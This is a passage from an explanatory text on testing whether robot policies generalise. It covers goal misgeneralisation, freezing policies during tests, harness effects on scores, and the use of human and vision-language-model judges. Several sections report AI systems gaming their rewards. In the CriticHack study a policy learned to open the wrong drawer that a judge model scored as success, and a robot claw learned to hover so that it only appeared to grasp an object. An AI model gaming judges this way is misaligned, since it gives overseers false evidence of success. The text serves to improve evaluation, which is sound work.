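Brown and Young built a model to predict these preferences from the training history alone. It gives every object a value, v, by adding up values for its colour and shape. If objects A and B are present, the predicted chance that the agent reaches A first is

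P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. In the basic case without distractors, each stage of simulated training moves the value of the training object towards a fixed target and divides the change between its colour and shape. A table of fitted numbers determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.

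A simplified version shows why history matters. Suppose all values start at 0, the target is 1, and colour and shape always receive equal shares of any change.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After the red diamond, red is already worth 0.5, so the red cross needs only another 0.5 to reach the target. Both agents end up valuing a red cross at 1 and would have the same success rate with it. But given a red ring and a blue cross, the first agent would be equally likely to choose either, while the second would choose the ring about 1.65 times as often as the cross.

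The full model predicted behaviour well, though not perfectly. Brown and Young measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when predicted and observed frequencies match. The average error was 0.153 for training histories left out of the fitting, compared with 0.368 for a guess that all three outcomes were equally likely. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, its error for agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the last stage.

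On the data used for fitting, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs with a clear preference. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the outcome of reaching neither object and rescaled the other two. Including the order of the stages helped only a little. A version that ignored order had an error of 0.155 on histories left out of the fitting, so most of the model's success came from information about which objects an agent had trained on.

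It would be hard to apply this model to a robot arm in a kitchen. Brown and Young tested one type of network and one learning algorithm in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. They knew in advance that every object consisted of a colour and a shape, whereas a real cup has many more features, and nobody has a complete list of the ones a network uses. The study also does not show whether the same rules would apply to a VLA, which has a long training history before reinforcement learning begins. Still, it gives testers a reason to check which cues the base policy follows when they conflict, since reinforcement learning may strengthen an existing preference.

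### Does the robot really have a goal?

A sceptic could object that "goal" is too strong a word for a network that turns images into movements. The agent in CoinRun may not represent the end of the level. It may just press right in most situations and jump at obstacles. Describing this as pursuing the wrong goal could suggest foresight and persistence that nobody has tested for.

Evidence from inside the network gives the sceptic some support. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, a policy that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The team then replaced the wall with one that the character could walk through. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached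 it, the agent kept going right. The policy and the critic had learned different things, so it is hard to say that the agent as a whole had one goal.

The test does not depend on the answer to this question. "It heads for the wall" and "it moves right" are predictions about behaviour, and the experiment ruled out the first. Similarly, a tester who says the arm's goal is to pick up white objects need only mean that it will usually choose the salt shaker over the blue cup. If the arm does not do so, the tester should drop the description.

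Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to check whether a policy can reasonably be described as pursuing a goal. They compare how probable its movements would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it followed a fixed rule linking observations to actions. They constructed examples of both in a simple grid. Movements that always led to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for the movements of a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires an assumption about which goals are likely.

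Brown and Young offer a more practical check. For each agent, they fitted one score per object to three quarters of the object pairs, then used the scores to predict the agent's preferences in the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs that had a clear preference. They would have been less accurate for an agent that chose erratically, or one that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Describing these agents as having preferences therefore helps predict their choices, whatever happens inside the network.

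The sceptic is still right that a prediction should not go far beyond the test. If the arm repeatedly picks the salt shaker over the cup when both are in plain view, testers can reasonably expect it to do the same with other small white objects in plain view, but they have no evidence that it would move a box out of the way to reach one.

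## Running the test so that the robot cannot learn from it

Suppose the engineers put the blue cup and the white salt shaker in front of the arm but leave the reward switched on. When the arm lifts the shaker, it gets no reward, and the learning algorithm makes that choice less likely. By the fiftieth attempt, the arm may be lifting the cup almost every time. In that case, the test itself has removed the fault the engineers were looking for, at least for this cup and this shaker.

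This problem is harder for animal researchers, because they cannot switch off an animal's ability to learn. They can only control what the animal gets for its choices.

### Unrewarded sharks and pigeons that stopped pecking

One solution is to give no reward in the new situations. Fuss, Bleckmann and Schluessel (2014), in *The brain creates illusions not just for us*, trained young bamboo sharks to choose between two projected shapes by pressing their noses against the screen. Four of the sharks got food for choosing an empty square over a filled one. The researchers then tested them with a Kanizsa square, an arrangement of notched discs in which people see a square that has no outline. The alternative was a random arrangement of similar discs.

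The sharks might have stopped responding to the new shapes if they had learned that these never brought food, so Fuss and colleagues hid the test trials among familiar ones. Each session had ten regular trials and at most two test trials, with at least five regular trials between the two. The sharks got food in no more than eight of the ten regular trials, chosen at random and regardless of which shape the shark picked, so a missing reward did not identify a test. The four sharks chose the Kanizsa square in 83 of 112 test trials, or 74%.

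The method is slow. At two test trials per session, each shark's 28 test trials took at least 14 sessions. Another drawback is that a shark that gets food for a wrong choice in a regular trial may gradually lose what it learned in training.

Hiding the unrewarded trials does not always keep animals responding. In *Digital embryos*, Pusch, Packheiser and colleagues (2022) trained eight pigeons to sort computer-generated shapes into two classes by pecking a left or right key. A correct choice gave two seconds of access to grain, and a wrong one turned the lights off for two seconds. The birds learned with 20 shapes from each class, and the researchers gradually lowered the chance of food for a correct choice to 60%. They then mixed in ten new shapes from each class and gave neither food nor darkness after a choice on these. Four pigeons refused to peck at all.

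Pusch and colleagues repeated the test, but gave food after every choice about a new shape, right or wrong. All eight birds now responded. They were correct in 91.4% of trials with new shapes and 91.8% of trials with familiar ones. Because either choice about a new shape brought food, a bird could not learn from the food which class the shape belonged to, and a guessing bird would have had no reason to become more accurate.

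The four pigeons that had responded in the first test performed almost identically in the second, which suggests that the extra food did not inflate their scores. There is no such comparison for the other four. The second test was also a slightly weaker test of new shapes, because at least some of the birds had already seen them in the first.

### Why switching off the reward is not enough

Engineers can stop a robot from learning during the test by freezing its policy. Setting the reward to zero is not enough, though some engineers may think it is. If the learning algorithm is still running, it will update the policy on a reward of zero as it would on any other reward, and this can do the policy a lot of damage.

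Many algorithms learn from the difference between the reward and what the critic, the network that estimates how well the robot will do, expected:

A = r − V

Here r is the reward for the attempt, V is the expected reward, and A is called the *advantage*. If A is positive, the algorithm makes the movements in that attempt more likely, and if A is negative, it makes them less likely. After successful training, V may be about 0.95. The effect of a test with new cups then depends on how the testers set the reward:

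| Reward during the test | A after a lift | A after a drop | Effect on the policy at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for a lift | +0.05 | −0.95 | It learns to lift the new cups |
| Never | −0.95 | −0.95 | Whatever it does becomes less likely, including good lifts |
| Always | +0.05 | +0.05 | Whatever it does becomes slightly more likely, including drops |

In the second row, the arm starts to lose a working skill, a little like a pigeon that stops pecking. The effect fades as the critic learns to predict no reward, but by then the policy may be worse. The third row corresponds to the pigeons' second test and does the least harm. Both rows still change the policy, which freezing the weights would prevent.

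A frozen policy also keeps acting without a reward. In most designs, the reward goes to the learning algorithm and never reaches the network that chooses the movements, so testers do not need to hide the new situations among rewarded ones. If the network does take the latest reward as an input, testers have to decide what number to send, and even a constant zero may change how the robot behaves.

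A frozen policy can still respond to unintended cues, a problem that animal researchers also face. Fuss and colleagues put food in both feeders before every trial and stirred the water afterwards, so that neither the experimenters' preparations nor the smell of food would reveal the right side. A robot arm with a camera could pick up similar hints, such as an operator always leaving the target cup nearest to the edge or standing beside it.

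Familiar trials also help engineers detect changes in the hardware during a long test. Motors warm up, gripper pads wear and cameras shift. According to Understanding Robots, some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. If the engineers test all the trained cups in the morning and all the new ones in the afternoon, these changes will look like a failure to generalise. Mixing the two at random, as Pusch and colleagues did, spreads the changes over both. A fall in success with the trained cups would then point to a hardware fault, since the policy has not changed.

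### What has to stay fixed

Parts of a robot other than the policy's weights can change during a test and affect what it does. The critic is one of them if the robot uses it while acting. In the best-of-N method that Korniak and colleagues tested, the policy proposes several movements and the critic picks one. If the policy were frozen but the critic kept learning, the robot could still improve from one attempt to the next.

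Many algorithms also keep a store of past attempts, called a replay buffer, and learn from it repeatedly. Test attempts saved there have no effect while the weights are frozen, but if training resumes, the algorithm will learn from them and the test cups will no longer be new. The simplest protection is to save test attempts somewhere the training program cannot read.

Input normalisation is easier to miss. Neural networks learn better when their inputs have similar scales, so the software often subtracts a running average μ from each sensor reading and divides by a running standard deviation σ:

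x' = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose a sensor in the arm's wrist measures the weight of the cup. The training cups weighed between 200 and 350 grams, spread evenly, so μ is 275 and σ is about 43. A 450-gram cup gives x' ≈ 4, far outside the training range. If μ and σ keep updating during a long test with such cups, μ drifts towards 450 and x' towards zero, the value an average training cup had. The network then receives a different input for the same cup, even without any reward or change to its parameters. The robot might then grip the cup too loosely. In another case the drift might help, by making strange readings look familiar. Either way, the score depends on how long the test lasts and the order in which the cups appear.

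Some policies keep an internal state that summarises what they have sensed so far, and the software should clear this memory before each attempt. Memory is a bigger problem with general-purpose language models that control robots, because they can learn a lot from text without any change to their weights. If a record of a failed attempt is still in the model's input, or in notes it has saved, the model may avoid the same mistake next time.

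The information a model can carry forward may affect its score dramatically. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model on a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. These were not robot tests, and carrying information forward within a game is a legitimate part of playing it. For a robot, the tester has to decide where an attempt ends and make sure that nothing carries over to the next one unless it would also carry over when the robot is in use.

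Some robot control systems learn by saving computer code. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an approach in which a language model writes programs to move the robot, and the system keeps functions that worked so that later programs can use them. Testers who want a frozen system must also prevent changes to the saved functions.

*Harness optimisation* is the automatic improvement of the code around a model. *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* repeatedly revised robot-control code based on earlier results. A single coding agent succeeded in 210 of 700 attempts at held-out tasks, while the revised code succeeded in 490 with the same model and tools, so all of the improvement was in the code. The project handled its test correctly in one important respect, because it ran a fixed copy of the code and made no calls to a language model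 to write more.

Testers can check whether any file the robot uses changed during the test by comparing each file's checksum from before and after. A checksum is a short number that changes if the file changes. Restarting the software from the saved files before each attempt also clears anything left in working memory.

### The same model under different control software

The controller turns a policy's outputs into movements. It may limit the speed, smooth the path, set how often the policy gets a new camera image, or stop the arm when it meets resistance. An engineer who adjusts any of these during a test has changed the system being tested, even if the policy is the same.

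An experiment by Robocurve, a start-up backed by Y Combinator that tests AI models on real robots, has shown how large the effect can be. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong in eWeek, describes how OpenAI's Astra controlled physical robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Robocurve compared its original control software with a version that let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands in each response. Both versions allowed the same number of calls to the model.

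| | Original software | Modified software |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of model use per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Each version had only ten attempts, but if the software had made no difference, all five failures would fall under the same version only about 3% of the time. The fall in time and cost also suggests that the software made a difference. Someone who knew only that Astra had succeeded 5 times in 10 might have concluded that it could not reliably handle bottles.

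An Nvidia test on its simulated RoboLab tasks gave a smaller difference. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked in a persistent session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Each successful task cost about $36.40 in the persistent session, against $1.96 with direct control. If the session continues from one attempt to the next, the higher rate may include learning during the test. If it restarts each time, the difference comes from how the model works within an attempt.

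Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic had language models control several robots, using methods that ranged from setting the force of each motor to giving high-level instructions to a pretrained controller. A model that only gives high-level instructions does not need to be able to keep a robot upright. A success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and controller, and a test report should specify both.

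The comparison with the base policy is especially easy to spoil. Suppose the engineers test the base policy in March, train it until June, and improve the gripper's force control during those months. If success with red cups rises from 55% to 75%, they cannot tell how much of the increase came from training. They need to retest the base policy with the improved force control.

### When the developers do the learning

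Developers can train a robot on a held-out test set by reusing the set, even if nothing in the robot changes during a test. They keep a change when the score rises and discard it otherwise, which is trial and error with the test score as the reward. This is much slower than reinforcement learning because each cycle may take a day and provide only a little information.

The finite-class bound from the discussion of training counts gives a rough idea of how slow. Imagine that the developers learn only one thing from each test, namely whether the new version beat the old one. Two outcomes are possible each time, so for any fixed way of responding to the results, m tests can lead to at most 2^m different final policies. Setting K = 2^m in the bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

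J(policy; D_new) ≥ Ĵ(policy) − √[(m ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

where Ĵ is the final policy's success rate on the N test situations, which the testers drew independently from D_new. With δ = 5%, the last term is the number of percentage points that a cautious reader should subtract from the score:

| Keep-or-discard decisions made with the test | 100 situations | 1,000 situations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 |
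| 10 | 22 | 7 |
| 100 | 60 | 19 |

These are worst cases, and the real overestimate will usually be much smaller. The table shows that a few looks at a large test do little harm, but the same number of looks at a small one can make its score hard to interpret, and most physical tests are small. Developers also tend to learn far more than one yes or no from each test. For example, a video of the arm knocking over a tumbler may suggest exactly what to change, and the overestimate could then exceed the worst cases in the table.

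Automated development could make this kind of leakage happen much faster. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project in which coding agents run eight two-armed robot stations. The agents read research papers, edit the training code, and try the results on the robots. They adopt methods that succeeded at other stations and drop those that failed. Eight agents reached full success at pushing a T-shaped block into place in about two hours, compared with about five hours for one agent.

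This is an efficient way to develop a policy, and the success rates of up to 99% show that the method can master the tasks it works on. But those tasks guided the search, so the rates are closer to training scores than to a test of generalisation. If a final set of objects were included in this process, the agents could tune the policy to it within an afternoon, and it would no longer test generalisation. The final set therefore needs protection in software as well as the locked cupboard that keeps it from engineers, with the results stored where the agents cannot read them.

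### The case for scoring a robot while it learns

Some researchers would object that preventing learning during the test takes away an ability that the robot will have in use. Versions of this objection appear in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* and in the work of Behdin and colleagues. On this view, a canteen robot that drops a new kind of tumbler twice and then lifts it reliably for years may be a better purchase than one that stays at a 75% success rate.

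The argument is strong when two conditions hold. The first is that the robot will get the same kind of feedback in use as it did in the test. If a researcher presses a key after each successful lift in the laboratory, and nobody will do so in the canteen, the robot is learning from feedback that it will not have later. The second is that early failures are acceptable. If there is only one dish, learning from breaking it comes too late. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, nine AI models controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to handle a breakable dish. Seven of the nine broke it at least once, although their instructions included a warning that it was fragile.

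Shanahan and colleagues sometimes agree with the critics of frozen tests. They describe a single long life of learning, with no boundaries between tasks, as the most realistic setting for an artificial agent and arguably the most promising one for acquiring common sense. Yet they would not count a new task as solved if the agent needed further training on it. These positions are compatible because an agent can learn throughout its life and still face each new task once before it has learned anything from that task.

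Shanahan and colleagues say that an animal with a causal understanding should tend to do well on the first trial, but the successful rooks in their example solved the rearranged trap tubes within a few trials. The difference is small but it matters, because a bird that first succeeds on its third trial has already had two chances to learn.

One trial per bird gives very little data, so animal researchers have good reason to accept several. Robots are easier to test because testers can restore a saved copy of the policy as often as they like, and each restored copy makes a first attempt.

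### Reporting success by attempt number

A single experiment can therefore measure both how well a robot copes on arrival and how quickly it learns. For an arm that will keep learning in use, it could work as follows:

1. The testers save everything that can change, including the weights, the experience store, the normalisation values and any notes or code.
2. They load the saved copy, give the arm a cup it has never encountered, and record whether the first attempt succeeds.
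3. They let the arm learn from the result, then record four more attempts with the same cup.
4. They restore the saved copy before moving on to the next cup.

If there are M cups, and X(c, k) is 1 when attempt k with cup c succeeds and 0 when it fails, the success rate at attempt k is

S(k) = [X(1, k) + X(2, k) + … + X(M, k)] / M

The first value, S(1), measures generalisation. It satisfies the condition that makes progressive validation work, since the arm has not yet trained on the cup. The later values measure adaptation. Two arms with 100 new cups each might produce these results:

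| Attempt with a new cup | First arm | Second arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 2 | 76% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 80% |
| 4 | 74% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 100% |
| All five | 75% | 75% |

Each arm succeeded in 375 of 500 attempts, so the totals in the bottom row cannot show which one to choose. A café where customers bring their own cups should choose the first arm, because it will handle most cups only once. A canteen that uses the same crockery every day should choose the second, provided that it can supply the feedback and tolerate the early failures.

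Success can rise from attempt 1 to attempt 5 for reasons other than learning. For example, the operator may get better at placing an awkward cup. The testers can check for this by running a frozen copy of the policy through the same five attempts. If the frozen copy improves as much as the learning copy, something other than the robot has changed.

Learning about new cups can also damage older skills. Shanahan and colleagues point to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that trains on a new task loses its ability to do earlier ones. After the fifth attempt, and before restoring the saved copy, the testers could run a few attempts with the original white cup to check whether the second arm's improvement came with a loss of skill on that cup.

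Restoring the copy after each cup means the test can't measure how much the arm would improve in use, where it would keep what it learned from one cup and might need fewer attempts with the next. The testers can measure this in a separate run without restoring, with the cups in random order. Late in that run, the cups are still unfamiliar, but the arm has already learned from all the earlier ones. The testers should therefore plot the first attempts in order and not average them with those from the run with restoring.

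### Five practice runs with a humanoid

The breakable dish was added to a larger test, AA-Robotics-Sim, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. The test had ten household and industrial tasks. Nine language models took turns controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced.

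Each model got five practice runs per task to develop a strategy and save instructions for later. The scored attempts then took place in unfamiliar scenes, with changes to the room layout, lighting and other details. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The scores give credit for partial progress, and Astra completed the task in 61 of its 100 attempts.

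The design is sensible for systems that learn by writing themselves notes. It separates practice from scoring, and a model that saved only the exact route across one room would do badly when the furniture moved. Scoring uses new scenes but the same tasks, so a high score shows that a model can apply what it learned about a task in a changed room, but not how it would handle a task it had never practised.

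A score after five practice runs also reflects both what a model could already do and how quickly it learned. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but they may have been able to do this from the start or may have needed all five runs. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, even after five practice runs.

Artificial Analysis could separate the two by adding scored attempts before the first practice run and after each of the five, always in new scenes. With ten tasks and ten attempts at each, this would take 600 scored attempts per model instead of 100. To keep the extra attempts from adding to the practice, the testers would delete anything the model wrote during each attempt and restore the instructions from the latest practice run. Otherwise, a model would start its fifth practice run with the experience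 of 50 scored attempts at the task as well as four practice runs.

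## Scoring attempts without the training reward

A frozen policy no longer learns from the reward, but testers may still use the reward to score its attempts. This is often the easiest option, because the reward model or classifier is already running. But if the reward counts some kinds of failure as success, training will probably have made those failures more common.

A learned reward may also misjudge unfamiliar situations. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warned that a policy can reach states unlike any its success classifier learned from, and the classifier may then label them successes. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy in unfamiliar settings for a model of the same name, which watches a robot's attempt and estimates whether it succeeded. On a familiar robot model, it scored a random success above a random failure 99.3%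 of the time. With unfamiliar labs and robots, this fell to 89.0%, slightly below the 90.0% of the general model it was built from.

Engineers can keep a reward model up to date by retraining it on the policy's latest attempts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* that retraining improved success in unfamiliar real-world conditions by 15% to 20% over a fixed reward model. But a changing reward model is even worse than a fixed one for evaluating the policy, because the same attempt could get different scores before and after retraining.

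### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learned to earn reward without doing its task, which was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model that uses eight frames of an attempt to estimate the probability of success. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on a real Franka arm. Each row of the table gives percentages of 120 trials on the real arm.

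| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained with Robometer's reward | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained with the simulator's own record of success | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Training with Robometer's reward raised the success rate, so a team that tracked only successes would think that training had worked. But the share of trials in which the robot opened the wrong drawer nearly tripled, ending 14 percentage points higher than when the reward came from the simulator's record (95% interval about 4 to 25 points).

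Opening the wrong drawer earned a high reward, so it was not goal misgeneralisation. Before training, Robometer gave simulated attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average reward of 0.61, almost as much as the 0.64 it gave successes. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures made little progress.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If training finds the best possible compromise, then for each kind of attempt

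share after training ∝ share before training × average of e^(r/β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, any kind of attempt whose reward is above average becomes more common. Suppose that every attempt of one kind earns the average reward for that kind, and that β is 0.5. In the simulation, successes started at 17.2% and wrong drawers at 14.1%. The formula predicts that they rise to about 30% and 23%, and the measured figures were about 27% and 25%. Both kinds replaced attempts in which the robot achieved little, even though the reward slightly preferred successes.

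Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Guessing would give 50%. A standard accuracy check would have missed this problem because most failures were easy to recognise. Tests of a judge should therefore include failures that look like successes.

A policy can earn reward without succeeding at its task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which the reward from a vision-language model rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

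People can make the same mistake when they supply the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how a robot claw learned from a person who watched it on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. A second person watching the same screen would probably have been fooled too. To be independent, a judge therefore needs different evidence, such as another camera angle or a scale under the table.

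### People with a written rule

The main alternatives to the training reward differ in cost, bias and repeatability.

| Method | Cost | Likely bias | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a written success rule | Someone must watch every attempt | Hoping that one policy wins, unless the judge does not know which policy ran | Good for short attempts and clear rules |
| Partial credit | More decisions for each attempt | The points chosen for each step | Lower where steps are hard to tell apart |
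| Side-by-side comparison | Two attempts in every scene, and someone to compare them | A taste for smooth or fast movement | Depends on how far judges share the same priorities |
| Vision-language model | Little human time once someone has checked the model | Varies with the model and the task | A new wording of the instruction can change the verdict |

For the cup-picking arm, the rule might be that an attempt succeeds if the gripper holds the requested cup at least 10 cm above the table for three seconds before time runs out. The arm may retry its grip, but knocking over another object counts as a failure. The testers should write the rule before they see any results, since they will otherwise be tempted to adjust it for each borderline case.

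The judges should not know which policy they are watching. A computer can choose the order of the policies and keep their names hidden until scoring is over. Two people can score the recordings separately, and a third can settle disagreements. A judge may still recognise a policy by how it moves, so if the scoring rule is about where an object ends up, the judges could look only at the final images.

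People who watch the same video do not always agree about what they saw. For *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark of models that generate robot videos, two annotators independently examined each of 914 clips. They agreed on whether a clip contained a failure with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If both annotators marked half the clips as failures, 0.74 would mean that they agreed on 87% of them. Kappa was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds but 0.63 for those over 80 seconds, so for long tasks, more of the attempts need to be scored by two people. These clips came from video models, and agreement on recordings of real robots may differ.

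A single group of judges can hold several laboratories to the same standard. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a project called ManipulationNet, in which a central committee verifies every performance that a laboratory submits.

### Partial credit

A yes-or-no score gives the same result to an arm that drops the cup at the last moment and one that never moves. Partial credit distinguishes them with, for example, a score of 25 for reaching the right cup, 50 for gripping it, 75 for lifting it and 100 for holding it for three seconds. Partial credit is most useful when nearly every attempt fails, since two policies with no successes may still differ in how far they get.

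However, the average can be misleading. An arm that always grips the cup but never lifts it would score 50, and so would one that completes the task half the time and does nothing in the other attempts. Only the second would be any use in a canteen. Testers should therefore report the success rate alongside the average, and ideally how many attempts ended at each step.

The choice of steps can also reward the wrong behaviour. If "lifts an object" earned points, an arm that picked up the salt shaker would get most of the points for picking up the cup. The scale should give no points for progress with the wrong object, and testers should count such attempts separately, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawers.

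Rating scales from different projects are hard to compare. Navasardyan and colleagues collected attempts from 14 public sources and had to convert their labels into successes and failures. In one source, an operator marked each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed, while another rated attempts from 1 to 5. They left out the suboptimal attempts and those rated 4 because they were ambiguous. A success rate based on these labels would depend on which ones counted as success.

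### Blind side-by-side comparison

Judges often find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to score each one. In RoboArena (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators compared policies in pairs without knowing which was which. Navasardyan and colleagues report that these comparisons covered seven policies and 600 episodes at seven institutions.

In such a test, both policies face the same scene, with the objects returned to the same places in between. A difficult cup or a dim lamp then affects both of them, which makes the comparison fair without requiring every laboratory to build an identical kitchen. To combine the results, researchers commonly give each policy a strength θ and choose the values that best fit

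P(A beats B) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

The formula can then rank policies that were never compared directly, provided that a chain of comparisons connects them. It gives each policy a single score, so it fits badly if policy A is better with cups and policy B is better with bottles.

A ranking also gives no indication of how often any policy succeeds. Suppose the judge looks only at success, and the two policies' results in a scene are independent:

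| Success rates of A and B | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| 50% and 10% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

In both rows, A wins 45% of the comparisons, loses 5% and ties the rest. A canteen manager would want to know whether the tied attempts both succeeded or both failed, so evaluators should record whether each attempt succeeded as well as which one they preferred.

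A test of generalisation has the same limitation. If two policies both get much worse with new cups, comparing them with each other may not reveal the drop. To measure it, testers need each policy's generalisation gap, which is the difference between its performance with the training cups and with the new ones.

### Vision-language models as judges

Watching thousands of attempts takes time, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models to judge whether each one succeeded. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues explored this approach in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023). Navasardyan and colleagues tested how well it works now by giving 13 models the instruction and either the recording or still images from each of 2,197 attempts. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly.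 Guessing scores about 50%.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. It reached 90% on one source but only 60% on a set of assembly tasks, where no model scored higher. Judges were good at recognising which object had moved but poor at recognising whether a part had made contact. A peg that is fully in its hole may look different from one that isn't by only a few dozen pixels.

The models tended to label attempts as successes when the evidence was unclear. In one failed attempt, the gripper never closed, but from one angle some grapes appeared to be between its jaws. The model called the attempt a success even though it also had two other views that showed the grapes still on the table. Cropping the images to the important area raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 77.3% to 79.7%. A majority vote among the three best models scored 78%, against 76% for the best one alone, at about three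 times the cost. Some of the 13 models, such as GPT-4o, are now quite old, so newer ones may do better.

All five models that developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures scored slightly or clearly below the general models they started from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a model could score almost as well by calling every attempt a failure. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

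Other judges are mildly too strict. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's labels with human labels on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. The labels matched on 78 clips. GPT-5 correctly labelled 90% of failures but only 66% of successes. Testers cannot assume that a model judge will be lenient or strict without measuring it on their own task.

The wording of the instruction can also affect the judge's score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is about reward models that give the same attempt contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. A judge with this weakness could make the arm appear to fail a test of whether it understands new wordings. Testers can avoid this by giving the judge one fixed description of the task, whatever wording the arm received.

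### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's mistakes do not cancel out, and they usually make a drop in performance look smaller than it is. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge recognises and c the share of failures that it recognises. The judge accepts a share s of the successes and wrongly accepts a share 1 − c of the failures, so

reported rate = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

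Suppose s is 95% and c is 80%. If the arm truly succeeds in 90% of attempts with familiar cups and 50% with new ones, the judge reports

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 87.5%

0.95 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 57.5%

Such a judge multiplies every difference by s + c − 1, which is 0.75 here, so the true fall of 40 points looks like 30. With the rates that *OSCAR* measured for GPT-5, the reported figures would be about 60% and 38%, and the fall would look like 22 points.

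Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This turns 87.5% back into 90% and 57.5% back into 50%, but it also magnifies chance variation. When s + c − 1 is 0.75, a reported rate that is 3 points too high by chance becomes a corrected rate that is 4 points too high. The correction can even give an impossible result, such as turning a reported rate of 97% into about 103%.

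The correction becomes unreliable as s + c approaches 1. At exactly 1, the judge is equally likely to accept a success and a failure, so its verdict carries no information and the formula divides by zero. For RoboFAC-7B the sum is 1.067, because it correctly labelled all the failures but only 6.7% of the successes. If it judged 100 attempts, accepting one more would raise the corrected success rate by about 15 percentage points.

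The values of s and c may differ between the situations where testers measure them and those where they apply them. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of failures with familiar cups but only 60% with new ones. If the true success rate with new cups is 50%, its verdicts will give a rate of 67.5%. A tester who still uses 80% in the formula will correct this only to 63%.

Training can change the judge's accuracy even when the situations stay the same, because it changes which failures occur. One published way of training with Robometer ends an attempt when Robometer's estimate of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues found that this rule accepted 73% of successes and 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer in simulated drawer tasks. If it also accepted 5% of other failures, and these rates held on the real arm, it would have rejected 87% of all failures before reinforcement learning. A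 tester who used that figure to correct the measured success rate of the policy trained with Robometer would get about 41%, when the true rate was 17.5%.

The testers can avoid this by having people label a random sample of attempts for each policy in each kind of situation. They can then add the average difference between the people and the judge:

estimate = judge's rate over all attempts + (people's rate − judge's rate) in the sample

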